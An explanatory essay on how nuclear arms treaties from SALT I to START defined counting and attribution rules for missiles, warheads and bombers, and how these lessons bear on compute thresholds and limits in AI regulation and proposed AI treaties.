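# Counting Rules and Attribution Conventions: From Arms Control to Limits on AI

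## What is a counting rule, and why does a limit need one?

A counting rule is an agreed definition of what counts as one unit under a numerical limit, and from what moment. A limit is a number that a party may not exceed, such as a number of missiles or warheads, or an amount of computation used to train an AI model. Most experience with counting rules comes from the nuclear arms agreements that the United States made with the Soviet Union, and later with Russia, from 1972 on. The last of these, New START, expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries with no legally binding curb on the strategic weapons they deploy (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Legislators and researchers have begun to write numbers into laws and proposals on AI, and these also require a clear definition of what is being counted.

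A treaty can set a limit without a counting rule. In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia each promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on 31 December 2012, but the text had no agreed definitions for identifying these warheads. Each government therefore declared whatever number it wished to count, and neither could confirm the other's figure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. The text also gave neither side a basis for disputing the other's declaration.

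### The weapons

Strategic nuclear weapons have the range to reach the other side's homeland, and three kinds of vehicle carry them. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is launched from land. The SALT II treaty of 1979, as reproduced by the National Academies, set its minimum range at 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the continental United States and the continental Soviet Union. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is launched from a tube in a submarine. A heavy bomber is a long-range aircraft that carries bombs or cruise missiles, which are small pilotless aircraft that fly on to the target.

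A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle from which a ballistic missile takes off. The warhead is the part that explodes, and a shell called a re-entry vehicle protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere. Each shell holds only one warhead (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*), so inspectors can count shells without looking inside them. Some missiles carry several warheads that can each strike a separate target, an arrangement called MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). "Deployed" usually means ready to launch. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, contrasts a weapon on a usable missile with one in a warehouse that nobody could launch quickly.

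### Four things a count must settle

The parties to any limit must agree on which unit to count, when to start counting it, how much each unit adds to the total, and what evidence to use in doubtful cases. Article III of the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) covers all four, and the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* gives the article in full.

Under the ceiling on delivery vehicles, a deployed missile and its launcher counted as one unit, as did a deployed heavy bomber. Pairing missile and launcher prevented a country from lowering its total by temporarily emptying silos. If a crew lifted a missile out of its silo and left it at the base, the silo still counted as containing it.

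Counting began at events that are hard to hide. A missile counted from the day it first left the factory, and a submarine's tubes from the day the submarine first entered the water. A bomber counted once its airframe left the assembly building. A silo counted once builders had dug it and poured the concrete, or twelve months after digging began, whichever came first. A later starting point would let a party stockpile nearly finished weapons outside the limit.

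A missile counted as one toward the ceiling on delivery vehicles but could count as several toward the separate ceiling on warheads. For existing missile types, the parties recorded the number of warheads to count per missile in an agreed database. For most new types, they counted the largest number of re-entry vehicles with which either side had flight-tested the missile.

Flight tests therefore served as evidence, and the negotiators had to define what a test showed. They counted both the re-entry vehicles a missile released and the release maneuvers it performed without releasing anything, so a missile that released three and rehearsed seven more counted as having ten. For weapons that looked alike, the treaty relied on distinguishability, a requirement that observers or inspectors be able to tell apart items that count differently. New long-range cruise missiles without nuclear warheads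 counted as nuclear unless they were distinguishable from nuclear ones. This put the burden of a doubtful case on the owner, who was best placed to remove the doubt.

### When one unit can do more

The worth of each unit matters as much as the number of units. In an invented example, two countries agree to have no more than 100 launchers each, and they agree on nothing else. Each launcher holds one missile and each missile carries one warhead, so each country can deliver 100 warheads. Engineers in one country then design a missile that fits the same launchers and carries ten warheads. Once all its launchers hold the new missile, that country has 1,000 warheads without breaking the agreement, because it still has only 100 launchers.

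A qualitative change is a change in what one counted unit can do while the number of units stays the same. The 1972 interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of launchers on both sides but did not limit warheads, which allowed both sides to add MIRVs, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

Counting warheads would protect the invented treaty against this one change, but not against others. A warhead that is more accurate or has a larger explosion still counts as one warhead. Any unit the parties choose will leave some qualities uncounted, so it is useful to ask which of those qualities engineers are likely to improve while the agreement lasts.

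### Ways of assigning the number

Under a type rule, a feature that one item has shown counts as present in every item of the same type. The phrase "once MIRVed, all MIRVed" summed up such a rule for certain Soviet missiles that had flown with both single and multiple warheads. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), American negotiators argued that nobody could tell how many re-entry vehicles a missile held once it was in its silo, so each missile had to count as carrying the largest number observed in tests of its type.

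Attribution means assigning an agreed number to an item regardless of what it actually carries. Under START, each American Trident D-5 submarine missile counted as eight warheads, although by 2010 most carried fewer, according to *New START* (Pifer, 2010). Attribution is often combined with a type rule, which determines which missiles receive the agreed number.

An actual-load rule counts what an item carries, and inspectors check it. New START had such a rule for missiles. Under the text in NTI's *New START Treaty*, each re-entry vehicle on a deployed missile counts as one warhead, so two missiles of the same type could count differently.

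These rules can give different totals for the same force. Suppose the country with 100 launchers has put the ten-warhead missile in all of them, but loads only 40 of the missiles with all ten warheads and the other 60 with one each.

| What the parties count | Total |
|---|---|
| Launchers | 100 |
| Warheads, by actual load | 460 |
| Warheads, with ten attributed to every missile of the type | 1,000 |

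The figure of 460 is correct on the day of the count, but the other country needs inspectors at the silos to trust it. That country can work out the figure of 1,000 from a distance by watching flight tests and counting silos, and 1,000 is also the number of warheads the force could carry if its owner loaded every missile fully.

The same trade-off runs through the whole history of counting rules, because what matters can be hard to check, and counting what is easy to observe instead can give the wrong total. Under START, most launchers counted as full until their owner eliminated them. For example, according to the State Department fact sheet *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, empty silos still counted as deployed after the United States had retired their missiles, as did 96 submarine tubes that could no longer hold a ballistic missile.

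Bomber warheads, by contrast, were undercounted. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on board its bombers, so an inspector counting actual loads would have found nothing. The New START negotiators settled on counting one warhead per bomber, a rule that Pifer calls somewhat arbitrary. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) calculated that this would leave about 450 American and 860 Russian warheads uncounted, given the forces of the time. By its account, the United States had wanted to count the actual bomber warheads, but this more accurate rule failed because Russia would not open the storage bunkers at its bomber bases to inspection.

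### The stages of an AI model's life

The AI models that lawmakers now address are networks of simple processing nodes. A model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its nodes, determine what it does. During training, the model processes very large amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. This first, long stage of training produces a base model.

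Post-training is further training of the base model. Developers may fine-tune it on selected examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever scored well. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A small model can gain much of a large one's performance this way. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes this as decoupling what a model can do in use from the original training run. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. It also takes computation, and the amount is adjustable because a model can produce many intermediate steps before it answers, or very few.

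The usual measure of this work is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) According to the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sixteen H100s, which are specialised AI chips made by Nvidia, take about a week to perform 10^22 operations. That is roughly a million billion operations per chip per second. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That is ten thousand times as many operations, and the same sixteen chips would need about 190 years to perform them.

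Regulators count training compute for much the same reason that arms negotiators counted silos. Compute correlates with what a model can do, and it is easier to quantify than the other ingredients of AI development, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) points out. The superintelligence treaty's drafters say they would rather limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, so they chose to limit compute, which can be observed.

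An AI model can also change qualitatively, much as an old silo can be fitted with a new missile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that since January 2025, improvements in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model whose training fell below a legal threshold might, with enough computation in use, become as powerful as models above it.

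The other elements of a count carry over in the same way. The unit could be a training run, a base model, or every version that developers derive from that model. Counting could begin when training starts, when it ends, or when the developer first puts the model to use. Someone also has to decide whether disputes are settled by the developer's records, measurements at the data centre, or tests of the model.

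### Limits and thresholds

A threshold is a number above which duties such as reporting or testing begin. Unlike a limit, it does not forbid going above the number. A country with one more launcher than a treaty allows is in violation, but a company that trains a model above a threshold has done nothing wrong, provided it then meets the duties.

Most AI rules in force are thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and places extra obligations on its developer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, calls this pattern "threshold-as-trigger" and finds it well established in advanced economies' regulation. California's SB 53 also uses a threshold, of 10^26 operations, to trigger duties to write safety frameworks and report incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

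Some proposals contain actual limits. The superintelligence treaty would set both a monitoring threshold and a limit. It would place training runs under monitoring from 10^22 FLOP, and forbid anyone to use more than 10^23 FLOP to post-train a model that already existed when the treaty took effect. A ban also needs a line above which checking begins. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which sorts the policies in eight proposals for international agreements, defines a "compute threshold" as the quantity of computation above which a violation becomes possible. The parties have to verify all computing power above that line to make sure that nobody uses it to break the agreement, though having that much is not in itself a breach.

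A limit needs a more accurate counting rule than a threshold does. If a threshold covers a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork. If it misses a dangerous one, the authorities can still adjust which models the rules cover, as the EU's AI Office has the power to do. A miscount under a limit either forbids something the parties meant to allow or permits something they meant to prevent. In a treaty between rivals, neither side can correct the error without the other's consent.

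## How did missile limits cope when one missile could carry many warheads?

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their strategic missiles in May 1972, after American engineers had begun to put more warheads on each missile. The five-year Interim Agreement, the part of SALT I that dealt with offensive weapons, froze land-based missiles at the existing number of silos, which the Arms Control Association gives as 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet. On submarines, the United States had 656 launch tubes and could go up to 710, while the Soviet Union had 740 and could go up to 950. Each side could add tubes only if it dismantled the same number of older launchers.

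The Soviet Union had the higher ceiling in both categories, so American officials defended the agreement by counting warheads. In June 1972 Alexander Haig, deputy to the national security adviser Henry Kissinger, wrote to Ronald Reagan that the 1,710 American missiles added up to about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 on the Soviet side (Kieninger 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*). That is about three and a half warheads per American missile. The same month, Kissinger told senators that the American lead in warheads would last throughout the agreement's term, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs of their own.

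Soviet engineers began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973, and the first missiles carrying them entered service in 1974. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008), which draws on Soviet archives, the Soviet ICBM force then gained about 500 warheads a year. By 1978–79 almost 500 of its missiles had multiple warheads and carried more than 3,000 between them, while the entire American ICBM force had about 2,200. The number of Soviet ICBMs hardly changed, and Podvig's table lists 1,416 in every year from 1976 to 1979. The United States still had more strategic warheads overall, but it had lost its lead in ICBM warheads during the term of an agreement that both sides were keeping.

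Putting several warheads on one missile also affected what each side could gain by attacking first. When every missile has one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile for each enemy missile it destroys in its silo. A missile with six accurate warheads might destroy several. *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World* (Potter, 1977) traces this "exchange ratio" argument to a group of scientists who set it out in 1962. The argument implies that in a crisis each government has a reason to fire before its own silos are hit.

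### Why the 1972 agreement left MIRVs free

The United States began flight-testing MIRVs in August 1968. Officials justified them as a cheap way to add firepower and as an answer to the anti-missile defences the Soviet Union was building around Moscow, because a large number of warheads could overwhelm a defence able to stop only a few. Gerard Smith, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American delegation, wanted both countries to freeze their launcher numbers and forgo both missile defences and MIRVs. He argued that without Soviet defences, the main reason for American MIRVs would disappear.

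In the summer of 1969 Smith warned President Nixon's National Security Council that agreements omitting some weapons "divert the arms race into the permitted channels" and may fool the people who sign them into thinking they have accomplished something. As an example of what the diverted race might look like, one of Kissinger's aides had calculated that if 400 of the large Soviet SS-9 missiles carried eight warheads each, they could aim 3,200 warheads at the American silos, or about three at each.

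Nixon and Kissinger wanted to keep the American lead in technology and would not let Smith propose the freeze. But Congress was pressing for a ban on MIRVs, so in April 1970 the administration offered one that, in Kieninger's account, it had designed for the Soviets to reject. The American draft would have banned testing and deployment but not production, and it required on-site inspections, which Moscow was known to oppose. The Soviets answered with a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and required no inspections. Each draft favored the country that wrote it, because the Americans had nearly finished testing and could have kept building MIRVs for storage, while the Soviets had not tested any and could have caught up by testing.

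The timing mattered because a ban looked easy to check before testing was complete and very hard to check afterwards. During flight tests, satellites, radars and ships can track a missile's release of several re-entry vehicles toward separate targets. Once the tests are over, a missile in a silo with several warheads can look exactly like one with a single warhead. Herbert Scoville, a former CIA official whose Senate testimony Potter quotes, thought that telling them apart would require access to the inside of the re-entry vehicle or something like a close-range X-ray, with too little notice for anyone to swap the contents. He doubted that either country would agree to this. The United States finished its tests in the summer of 1970.

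### How much of a chance was it?

Kieninger calls the decision "the MIRV mistake". The United States gave up the chance of a ban while it was ahead, and had little to offer in return for Soviet restraint once the Soviets were working on their own MIRVs. In May 1973 Kissinger proposed a halt to tests of MIRVs on Soviet land-based missiles. This would have left only the Americans with MIRVs on land-based missiles, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev flatly refused. Kissinger privately admitted that he was embarrassed to put forward such a cynical position.

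The administration's own records are strong evidence that Nixon chose to protect the MIRV programme. It is much less certain that a different choice would have produced a ban. Kieninger acknowledges that nobody knows how the Soviets would have answered Smith's proposed freeze, and their 1970 counter-proposal, which allowed testing, suggests they wanted MIRVs too.

Potter, writing at Stanford while the next treaty was under negotiation, argued that a verifiable ban was still possible after testing and deployment had begun. Both critics and supporters of American policy tended to believe that the chance had gone for good, but Potter considered this a myth because armed forces keep testing missiles for as long as they rely on them. The U.S. Air Force had averaged 43 launches a year since 1961, and it told Congress that a cut to between five and ten would seriously impair its ability to find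 faults caused by ageing. If the two countries banned all flights of land-based missiles with multiple warheads, commanders would gradually lose confidence in those missiles and press for replacements they could test. Each country could check the ban from outside, without counting deployed warheads.

Potter also thought critics overstated the danger. Submarines are hard to find, and by 1975 they carried 31 percent of each side's strategic launchers. MIRVs on submarines increased the number of warheads that would survive a surprise attack, which made such an attack less attractive. He therefore thought only land-based MIRVs needed to be removed.

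Potter concedes several of the proposal's weaknesses. Nobody could say how many tests a military needs to stay confident in its missiles, and a missile that has become too inaccurate to hit a silo can still destroy a city. The two governments did not adopt the proposal. It does show that the omission of 1972 was less final than many people believed, although by 1977 any remedy meant persuading two armed forces to give up weapons they already had.

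### The type rule in SALT II

In November 1974, at Vladivostok, President Ford and Brezhnev agreed that each country could have 2,400 strategic delivery vehicles, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. They needed a way to count vehicles toward the 1,320 limit. The American answer was a type rule, which Potter calls "all or nothing" counting. Kissinger described the principle as non-negotiable.

The SALT II treaty, signed in June 1979, applies it in three steps. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979) sets out these steps and the agreed statements that interpret them.

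The first step is to decide whether a missile type counts as MIRVed. It does if its owner has flight-tested it with two or more independently targetable re-entry vehicles, even if the same type has also flown with only one. The parties named the types that met this test. The land-based ones were the American Minuteman III and the Soviet SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, and the sea-based ones were the American Poseidon and Trident C-4 and the Soviet RSM-50.

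Next, if a launcher contains or launches a MIRVed missile, the parties treat it as a launcher developed and tested for MIRVs. Finally, all launchers of that type count toward the MIRV ceilings, except those used for tests and training. So an empty silo of that type counts, and so does one that holds a missile with a single warhead.

The parties also had to decide when a converted launcher would start to count as a MIRV launcher. A silo counted as soon as work on it definitely indicated conversion, and a submarine's tubes counted when the submarine first went to sea after conversion.

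There were three ceilings, one inside another. The table compares them with the numbers each country declared on the day it signed, as the Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces them.

| What counts | Ceiling | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs | 820 | 550 | 608 |
| The above, plus launchers of MIRVed submarine missiles | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
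| The above, plus heavy bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |

The two larger totals would also have included MIRVed ballistic missiles launched from aircraft, but neither country had any. Each country could choose its own mix within each ceiling. For example, it could replace land-based missiles with submarine missiles, but it could not go above 820 on land.

The ceiling of 820 on MIRVed ICBMs was new, since the Vladivostok agreement had put no separate limit on them. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance defended it in closed hearings in November 1977, later published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978). He said MIRVed ICBMs were the forces most likely to upset the strategic balance, but admitted that the treaty would probably not stop the Soviets from eventually being able to threaten the American silos. The ceiling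 of 1,200 was meant to offset the Soviet advantage in very large missiles. President Carter wanted it to be 120 below the overall limit, a gap that either side could fill only with bombers. The Soviets offered 1,250 before they accepted 1,200.

The rule depended heavily on how it distinguished one type of launcher from another. Jan Lodal, whose objections Potter reports, pointed out that the silos of the older American Minuteman II needed only minor changes to launch the MIRVed Minuteman III. Counting every launcher capable of firing a MIRVed missile would have brought many more American silos under the limit. Kissinger replied to this kind of objection that the United States could not secretly buy and deploy MIRVed missiles in significant numbers. The final text refers to launchers "developed and tested" for MIRVs, and the United States declared only 550 of its 1,054 silos under it.

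### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The hardest case for the rule was two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, which had 180 launchers between them. American analysts identified all of them as the type used for the SS-19, a missile with six independently targetable warheads (MIRVs). But intelligence indicated that some held the older SS-11, which had no MIRVs, and there was no hard evidence of how many. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, Fred Iklé told Kissinger in late September 1976 that Soviet negotiators had accepted the American rule for all SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 launchers except those at these two fields. The Soviets said that more of the launchers there held missiles without MIRVs than with them.

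Both positions were reasonable. The Soviets did not want to fill part of their limit with missiles they did not have. The Americans could not see into the silos, and accepting a Soviet declaration for these two fields would have left them little reason to refuse one elsewhere.

Carter raised the matter with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in September 1977. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Gromyko replied later that month that the problem was "artificially contrived", because launchers for MIRVed missiles had distinctive features that American satellites could see. He still agreed to count every launcher at both fields toward the 820, a decision he described as quite painful. He said Moscow had made it taking into account Carter's assurance that the treaty would not restrict how many of the heavy Soviet missiles within the 820 could have MIRVs.

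A single sentence in the final text counts all ICBM launchers in the two fields toward the MIRV totals. Launchers there were counted by location, regardless of what a silo contained or whether it had the features Gromyko described, so neither government had to admit that it had been wrong. For launchers built or converted after the treaty took effect, the parties required visible external differences between those with MIRVs and those without, which should have prevented the same dispute from recurring.

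### The freeze on warheads per missile

The type rule sorted launchers into those with MIRVs and those without, so a missile with three warheads used up one place under the ceiling, as did a missile with ten. With this rule alone, the treaty would have repeated the omission of 1972 on a smaller scale, because engineers could have kept adding warheads to missiles that already counted as MIRVed.

The parties closed this gap with a freeze. Neither could test or deploy an existing type of ICBM with more re-entry vehicles than that type had carried in flight tests by 1 May 1979. They wrote the maximum for each type into the treaty: seven for the Minuteman III, four for the SS-17, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18. Each side could develop one new type of ICBM, with no more than ten re-entry vehicles. Submarine missiles could carry no more than fourteen, the number tested on the American Poseidon.

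Two supporting rules restricted preparations for carrying more warheads. In a test, a missile could not perform more release manoeuvres than its permitted number of re-entry vehicles, whether or not it released anything. A country also could not fit an existing MIRVed ICBM with re-entry vehicles lighter than the lightest it had already flown on that type of missile. Lighter ones would have left room for extra warheads within the same throw-weight, the total weight that a missile can deliver.

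The Minuteman III showed the difficulty of relying on test records. The United States had tested it with seven re-entry vehicles but never deployed it with more than three. Under the general rule, the Americans could have raised the load on their 550 missiles from 1,650 warheads to 3,850 without breaking the treaty. The parties therefore recorded an additional understanding that the United States had no plans to test or deploy the missile with more than three, and would not do so.

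Together with the ceiling of 820, the freeze allowed each country at most 8,200 warheads on MIRVed ICBMs, with ten on each missile. That was well below some American intelligence projections, which according to Podvig ran as high as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. But it was more than double the number the Soviets had at the time. These figures support Podvig's view that the treaty had only a moderate effect on MIRVs. Unlike the later START treaty, SALT II did not count warheads.

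### What the rule made possible to check

Each country could verify SALT II without sending anyone onto the other's territory, by using its own satellites, radars and other sensors, known as national technical means. Satellites could count silos and submarines, and monitoring flight tests showed which types of missile had MIRVs. Potter cites the analyst Ted Greenwood's conclusion that the United States could detect every long-range missile fired from a Soviet test site and that ships and aircraft near the impact area gathered the most useful data on the warheads.

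A country could still try to keep a missile out of the MIRV category. Carter raised with Gromyko the possibility that the Soviets might test a new missile with one warhead and later fit it with a MIRV system already proved on another missile. Gromyko asked since when the United States was a technically underdeveloped country, and suggested leaving the matter to experts. Greenwood had noticed that a missile could also release its re-entry vehicles so close together in a test that they resembled a simpler system, in which several warheads fall around a single target. SALT II did not count missiles with that simpler system as MIRVed, and many upgraded SS-11s used it to carry three warheads.

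The ceiling of 1,320 deployed MIRVed systems was high enough that the Soviets had little to gain from hiding any. Lodal calculated that even with a crash programme they could not reach it before about 1981. With a lower ceiling, each hidden missile would have mattered more, and the negotiators would have needed a more accurate count.

### How far the rule over-counted

With the archival figures, we can estimate the error, which American officials could not do at the time. The two governments agreed that on 1 November 1978 the Soviet Union had 576 launchers of MIRVed ICBMs. Podvig's table for 1978 lists the missiles the Soviets actually had in service, and six of its entries add up to 576. The table below combines two of those entries, the SS-18s with eight warheads and those with ten, in one row.

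| Soviet missiles in service, 1978 | Number | Number with MIRVs |
|---|---|---|
| SS-17 | 110 | 110 |
| SS-18 with eight or ten warheads | 146 | 146 |
| SS-18 with one very large warhead | 30 | 0 |
| SS-19 | 170 | 170 |
| UR-100U, an upgraded SS-11 | 120 | 0 |
| Total | 576 | 426 |

The first four rows are the three types that the treaty named. The last row is an inference from the arithmetic, because Podvig does not list missiles by field, but it fits the other evidence well. If 120 of the 180 launchers at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk held SS-11s, the Soviets were telling the truth in 1976 when they said most of the missiles there had no MIRVs.

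By this calculation, the rule overcounted missiles by 150, or about 35 percent. Most of the excess came from the two disputed fields and the rest from the single-warhead SS-18s. The Minuteman III was the only American ICBM with MIRVs, and the United States declared 550 launchers for its 550 missiles, so nearly all of the overcounted land-based missiles were Soviet.

The over-count did the Soviets little harm at first, since they were still more than 200 launchers below the ceiling of 820. It would have mattered once they reached the ceiling, because missiles without MIRVs would have taken up 150 of the 820 places. But a silo that already counted as MIRVed could receive a MIRVed missile without changing the total, so the rule gave the Soviets a reason to replace the weaker missiles with stronger ones. The number of UR-100U missiles fell from 120 in 1978 to 60 in 1979, and to none by 1984.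 The counting rule may have encouraged this, although the Soviets were replacing many of their older missiles in those years anyway. The incentive did not always prevail, since the 30 single-warhead SS-18s stayed in service into the mid-1980s.

The United States did not ratify SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so the treaty never entered into force. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Carter and then Reagan still agreed to observe its terms as long as the Soviets did. Reagan abandoned it in 1986. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Soviet violations he cited included deploying a second new type of ICBM when the treaty allowed only one.

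## How many warheads did a missile or a bomber count as?

SALT II limited the launchers of MIRVed missiles but did not count their warheads. In START, signed in July 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union limited both launchers and warheads. Each could deploy up to 1,600 missiles and heavy bombers, carrying up to 6,000 warheads in total, with at most 4,900 on ballistic missiles. Each side could calculate the other's total without counting actual warheads. It counted silos, submarine tubes and bombers, assumed that every launcher held a missile, and multiplied the count for each type by an agreed number of warheads, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) explains.

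Under START's counting rules, a "warhead" was a unit of account rather than a physical object, according to the official American commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*. A missile carrying five re-entry vehicles might count as eight warheads, and a bomber with room for twenty cruise missiles might count as ten.

### Missiles already in service

By December 1987 the negotiators had settled nearly all the warhead numbers that the treaty's database lists for existing missiles. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces* lists 50 Peacekeepers, a large American land-based missile, as 500 warheads, or ten each, and 500 Minuteman IIIs as 1,500, or three each. The 308 heavy Soviet SS-18s counted as 3,080. Under these rules and the rules for bombers, the United States had 10,563 warheads in September 1990 and the Soviet Union had 10,271,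 so each had to cut its total by a little over 40 percent.

Most of the listed numbers matched the largest load that the missile had carried in a flight test. For the Minuteman III, however, START listed the three warheads it carried when deployed rather than the seven it had carried in tests. The parties also counted the Soviet SS-11 as one warhead, even where it carried three that could not be aimed separately, but they made this exception only for the SS-11. On any new type of missile, each re-entry vehicle would count, whether or not it could be aimed separately.

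The listed number also limited how many re-entry vehicles a missile could carry. Under Article V of the treaty, as the U.S. State Department reproduces it, neither country could test or deploy a missile with more than its listed number, or raise that number later. No missile could carry more than ten. As long as the owner complied, the listed number could therefore overstate what a missile carried but not understate it.

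### New missiles and the 40 percent rule

The negotiators could not list numbers for missiles not yet designed, so a new type was counted as carrying the largest number of re-entry vehicles in any one of its flight tests, including rehearsed releases. Manoeuvres for releasing decoys did not count, provided they differed from those for releasing re-entry vehicles.

A count based on tests has a weakness, because the owner decides what to test. A country could build a missile powerful enough for several warheads, test it with one so that it counted as one, and add the rest later. SALT II had dealt with a similar risk by forbidding lighter re-entry vehicles on existing missiles. START instead set a minimum number of warheads based on the missile's lifting power, known informally as the 40 percent rule.

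To find the minimum number of warheads, the parties took 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight, divided it by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on that type, and rounded down. The missile counted as this minimum or the largest number of re-entry vehicles tested on that type, whichever was higher.

Suppose a hypothetical missile has a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and has been flown only with a single warhead. Forty percent of its throw-weight is 800 kilograms. If the warhead weighs 900 kilograms, 800 divided by 900 rounds down to zero, so the missile counts as one, the number tested. If the warhead weighs only 150 kilograms, 800 divided by 150 is 5.3, so the missile counts as at least five, although it has never flown with more than one. A country that wanted its new missile to count as one had to leave it little spare capacity, by either fitting a heavier warhead or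 building a smaller missile.

The 40 percent figure was a compromise. According to the American commentary, re-entry vehicles take up roughly half the throw-weight of a modern missile, and the rest goes to fuel, guidance and the mechanism that releases them. Some Soviet designs were less efficient, and the Soviet negotiators insisted on 40 percent so that no missile would be counted as carrying more warheads than it could. At 50 percent, the hypothetical missile with the light warhead would have counted as six warheads.

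The owner could not escape the rule by switching to a lighter warhead later, because a new type could not fly with lighter re-entry vehicles, or with more throw-weight, if that would raise the number of warheads it counted as. The invented missile that counts as one with a 900-kilogram warhead could therefore never fly with a warhead lighter than 400 kilograms, since 800 divided by anything less than 400 is more than two.

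The calculation also needed a throw-weight figure that the missile's owner could not understate. If throw-weight were judged only from test flights, the owner of the 2,000-kilogram missile could fly it with a payload of 300 kilograms. Forty percent of 300 is 120, which is less than one 150-kilogram warhead, so the missile would again count as one. To prevent this, the parties agreed that a new missile's throw-weight could not be set below the most it could theoretically deliver over a fixed distance, which was 11,000 kilometres for a land-based missile and 9,500 for a submarine missile. *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-weight Protocol*, another part of the official commentary, sets out the assumptions the owner had to make, such as full fuel tanks and no more than one or two percent of the fuel left unburned.

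The owner calculated this by its own methods, and the other side could check the result only with satellites, radars and similar sensors. If the two disagreed, the owner's figure applied until a joint commission of the two governments resolved the dispute. The rule therefore relied more on the owner's word than it appears from the arithmetic, although a large understatement would have been hard to reconcile with the size of the missile.

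The 40 percent rule did not automatically apply to a missile whose front section was of a fundamentally new design. Until the joint commission agreed on a rule, such a missile counted as carrying only the number of warheads it had been tested with. The negotiators could not know whether 40 percent would suit a design that nobody had seen, so they limited how many missile types could benefit from this exception. Each country could have no more than two such types while the treaty lasted.

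### Credit for removing warheads

Under a strict type rule, a country cannot lower its count by removing warheads from its missiles. If its navy takes three warheads off every missile of a type that counts as eight, each missile still counts as eight. START allowed an exception, known as downloading, that let a country lower the number of warheads counted for some of its existing missile types. These reductions could not total more than 1,250 warheads at any one time.

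The 1,250-warhead allowance was tight. The United States could use it for the Minuteman III and at most two other types. Cutting all 500 Minuteman IIIs from three warheads to one would have used up 1,000 of it. Reductions on the other types could not exceed four warheads per missile or 500 in total. Neither country could download heavy missiles, so the Soviet Union had to eliminate launchers to lower its count for the SS-18 and could not do so by claiming to have removed some of each missile's ten warheads.

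The main risk was that a country would take credit for removing warheads and later put them back. Several safeguards made this harder:

- Land-based missiles of one type that counted as different numbers could not share a base. Submarine missiles of one type that counted as different numbers could not be based on the same ocean.
- If the owner cut a missile's number by more than two, it had to destroy the platform that held the re-entry vehicles and install a new one. For the Minuteman III, any cut required a new platform.
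- Once a country had downloaded a land-based missile to six warheads, for example, it could not give any new land-based type more than six. A parallel rule covered submarine missiles. Reductions on the Minuteman III and the Soviet SS-N-18 did not trigger this restriction.

The platform rule was the most physical of these safeguards, because a missile whose platform has only three places cannot quickly take back seven warheads. But the negotiators never defined "platform", so each country decided for itself what to destroy, and the treaty had no procedure for checking that the country had destroyed it. Inspectors could still look at selected missiles to confirm that they carried no more than the listed number of warheads, so they could check what a missile was carrying more reliably than how quickly its owner could add more.

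The SS-N-18, a Soviet submarine missile, shows how the two governments handled a reduction that had already happened. In December 1987 they had agreed to count it as seven warheads. Late in 1990, Soviet officials announced that every SS-N-18 now carried three and that they had destroyed the platforms built for seven. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze confirmed this in a letter and added that the new front ends could not hold more than three. The Americans agreed to list the missile at three, but deducted four warheads for each deployed SS-N-18 from the Soviet allowance of 1,250, which left the Soviet Union less room to reduce other missiles.

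### Bombers

The same bomber can carry gravity bombs, cruise missiles or both, and the number of weapons depends on how its owner has equipped it. Negotiators tried several ways of deciding how many warheads a bomber should count as.

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), known as SALT II, limited each country to an average of 28 long-range cruise missiles per bomber equipped to carry them. Each bomber counted as carrying the most that any aircraft of its type was equipped for. The parties also agreed that existing types would carry no more than twenty, so the limit of 28 did not restrict those types and left room for larger aircraft in the future. For example, a country with 60 bombers that carried twenty missiles each could have added 40 new ones that carried forty each, which would have made 2,800 missiles on 100 bombers, an average of exactly 28.

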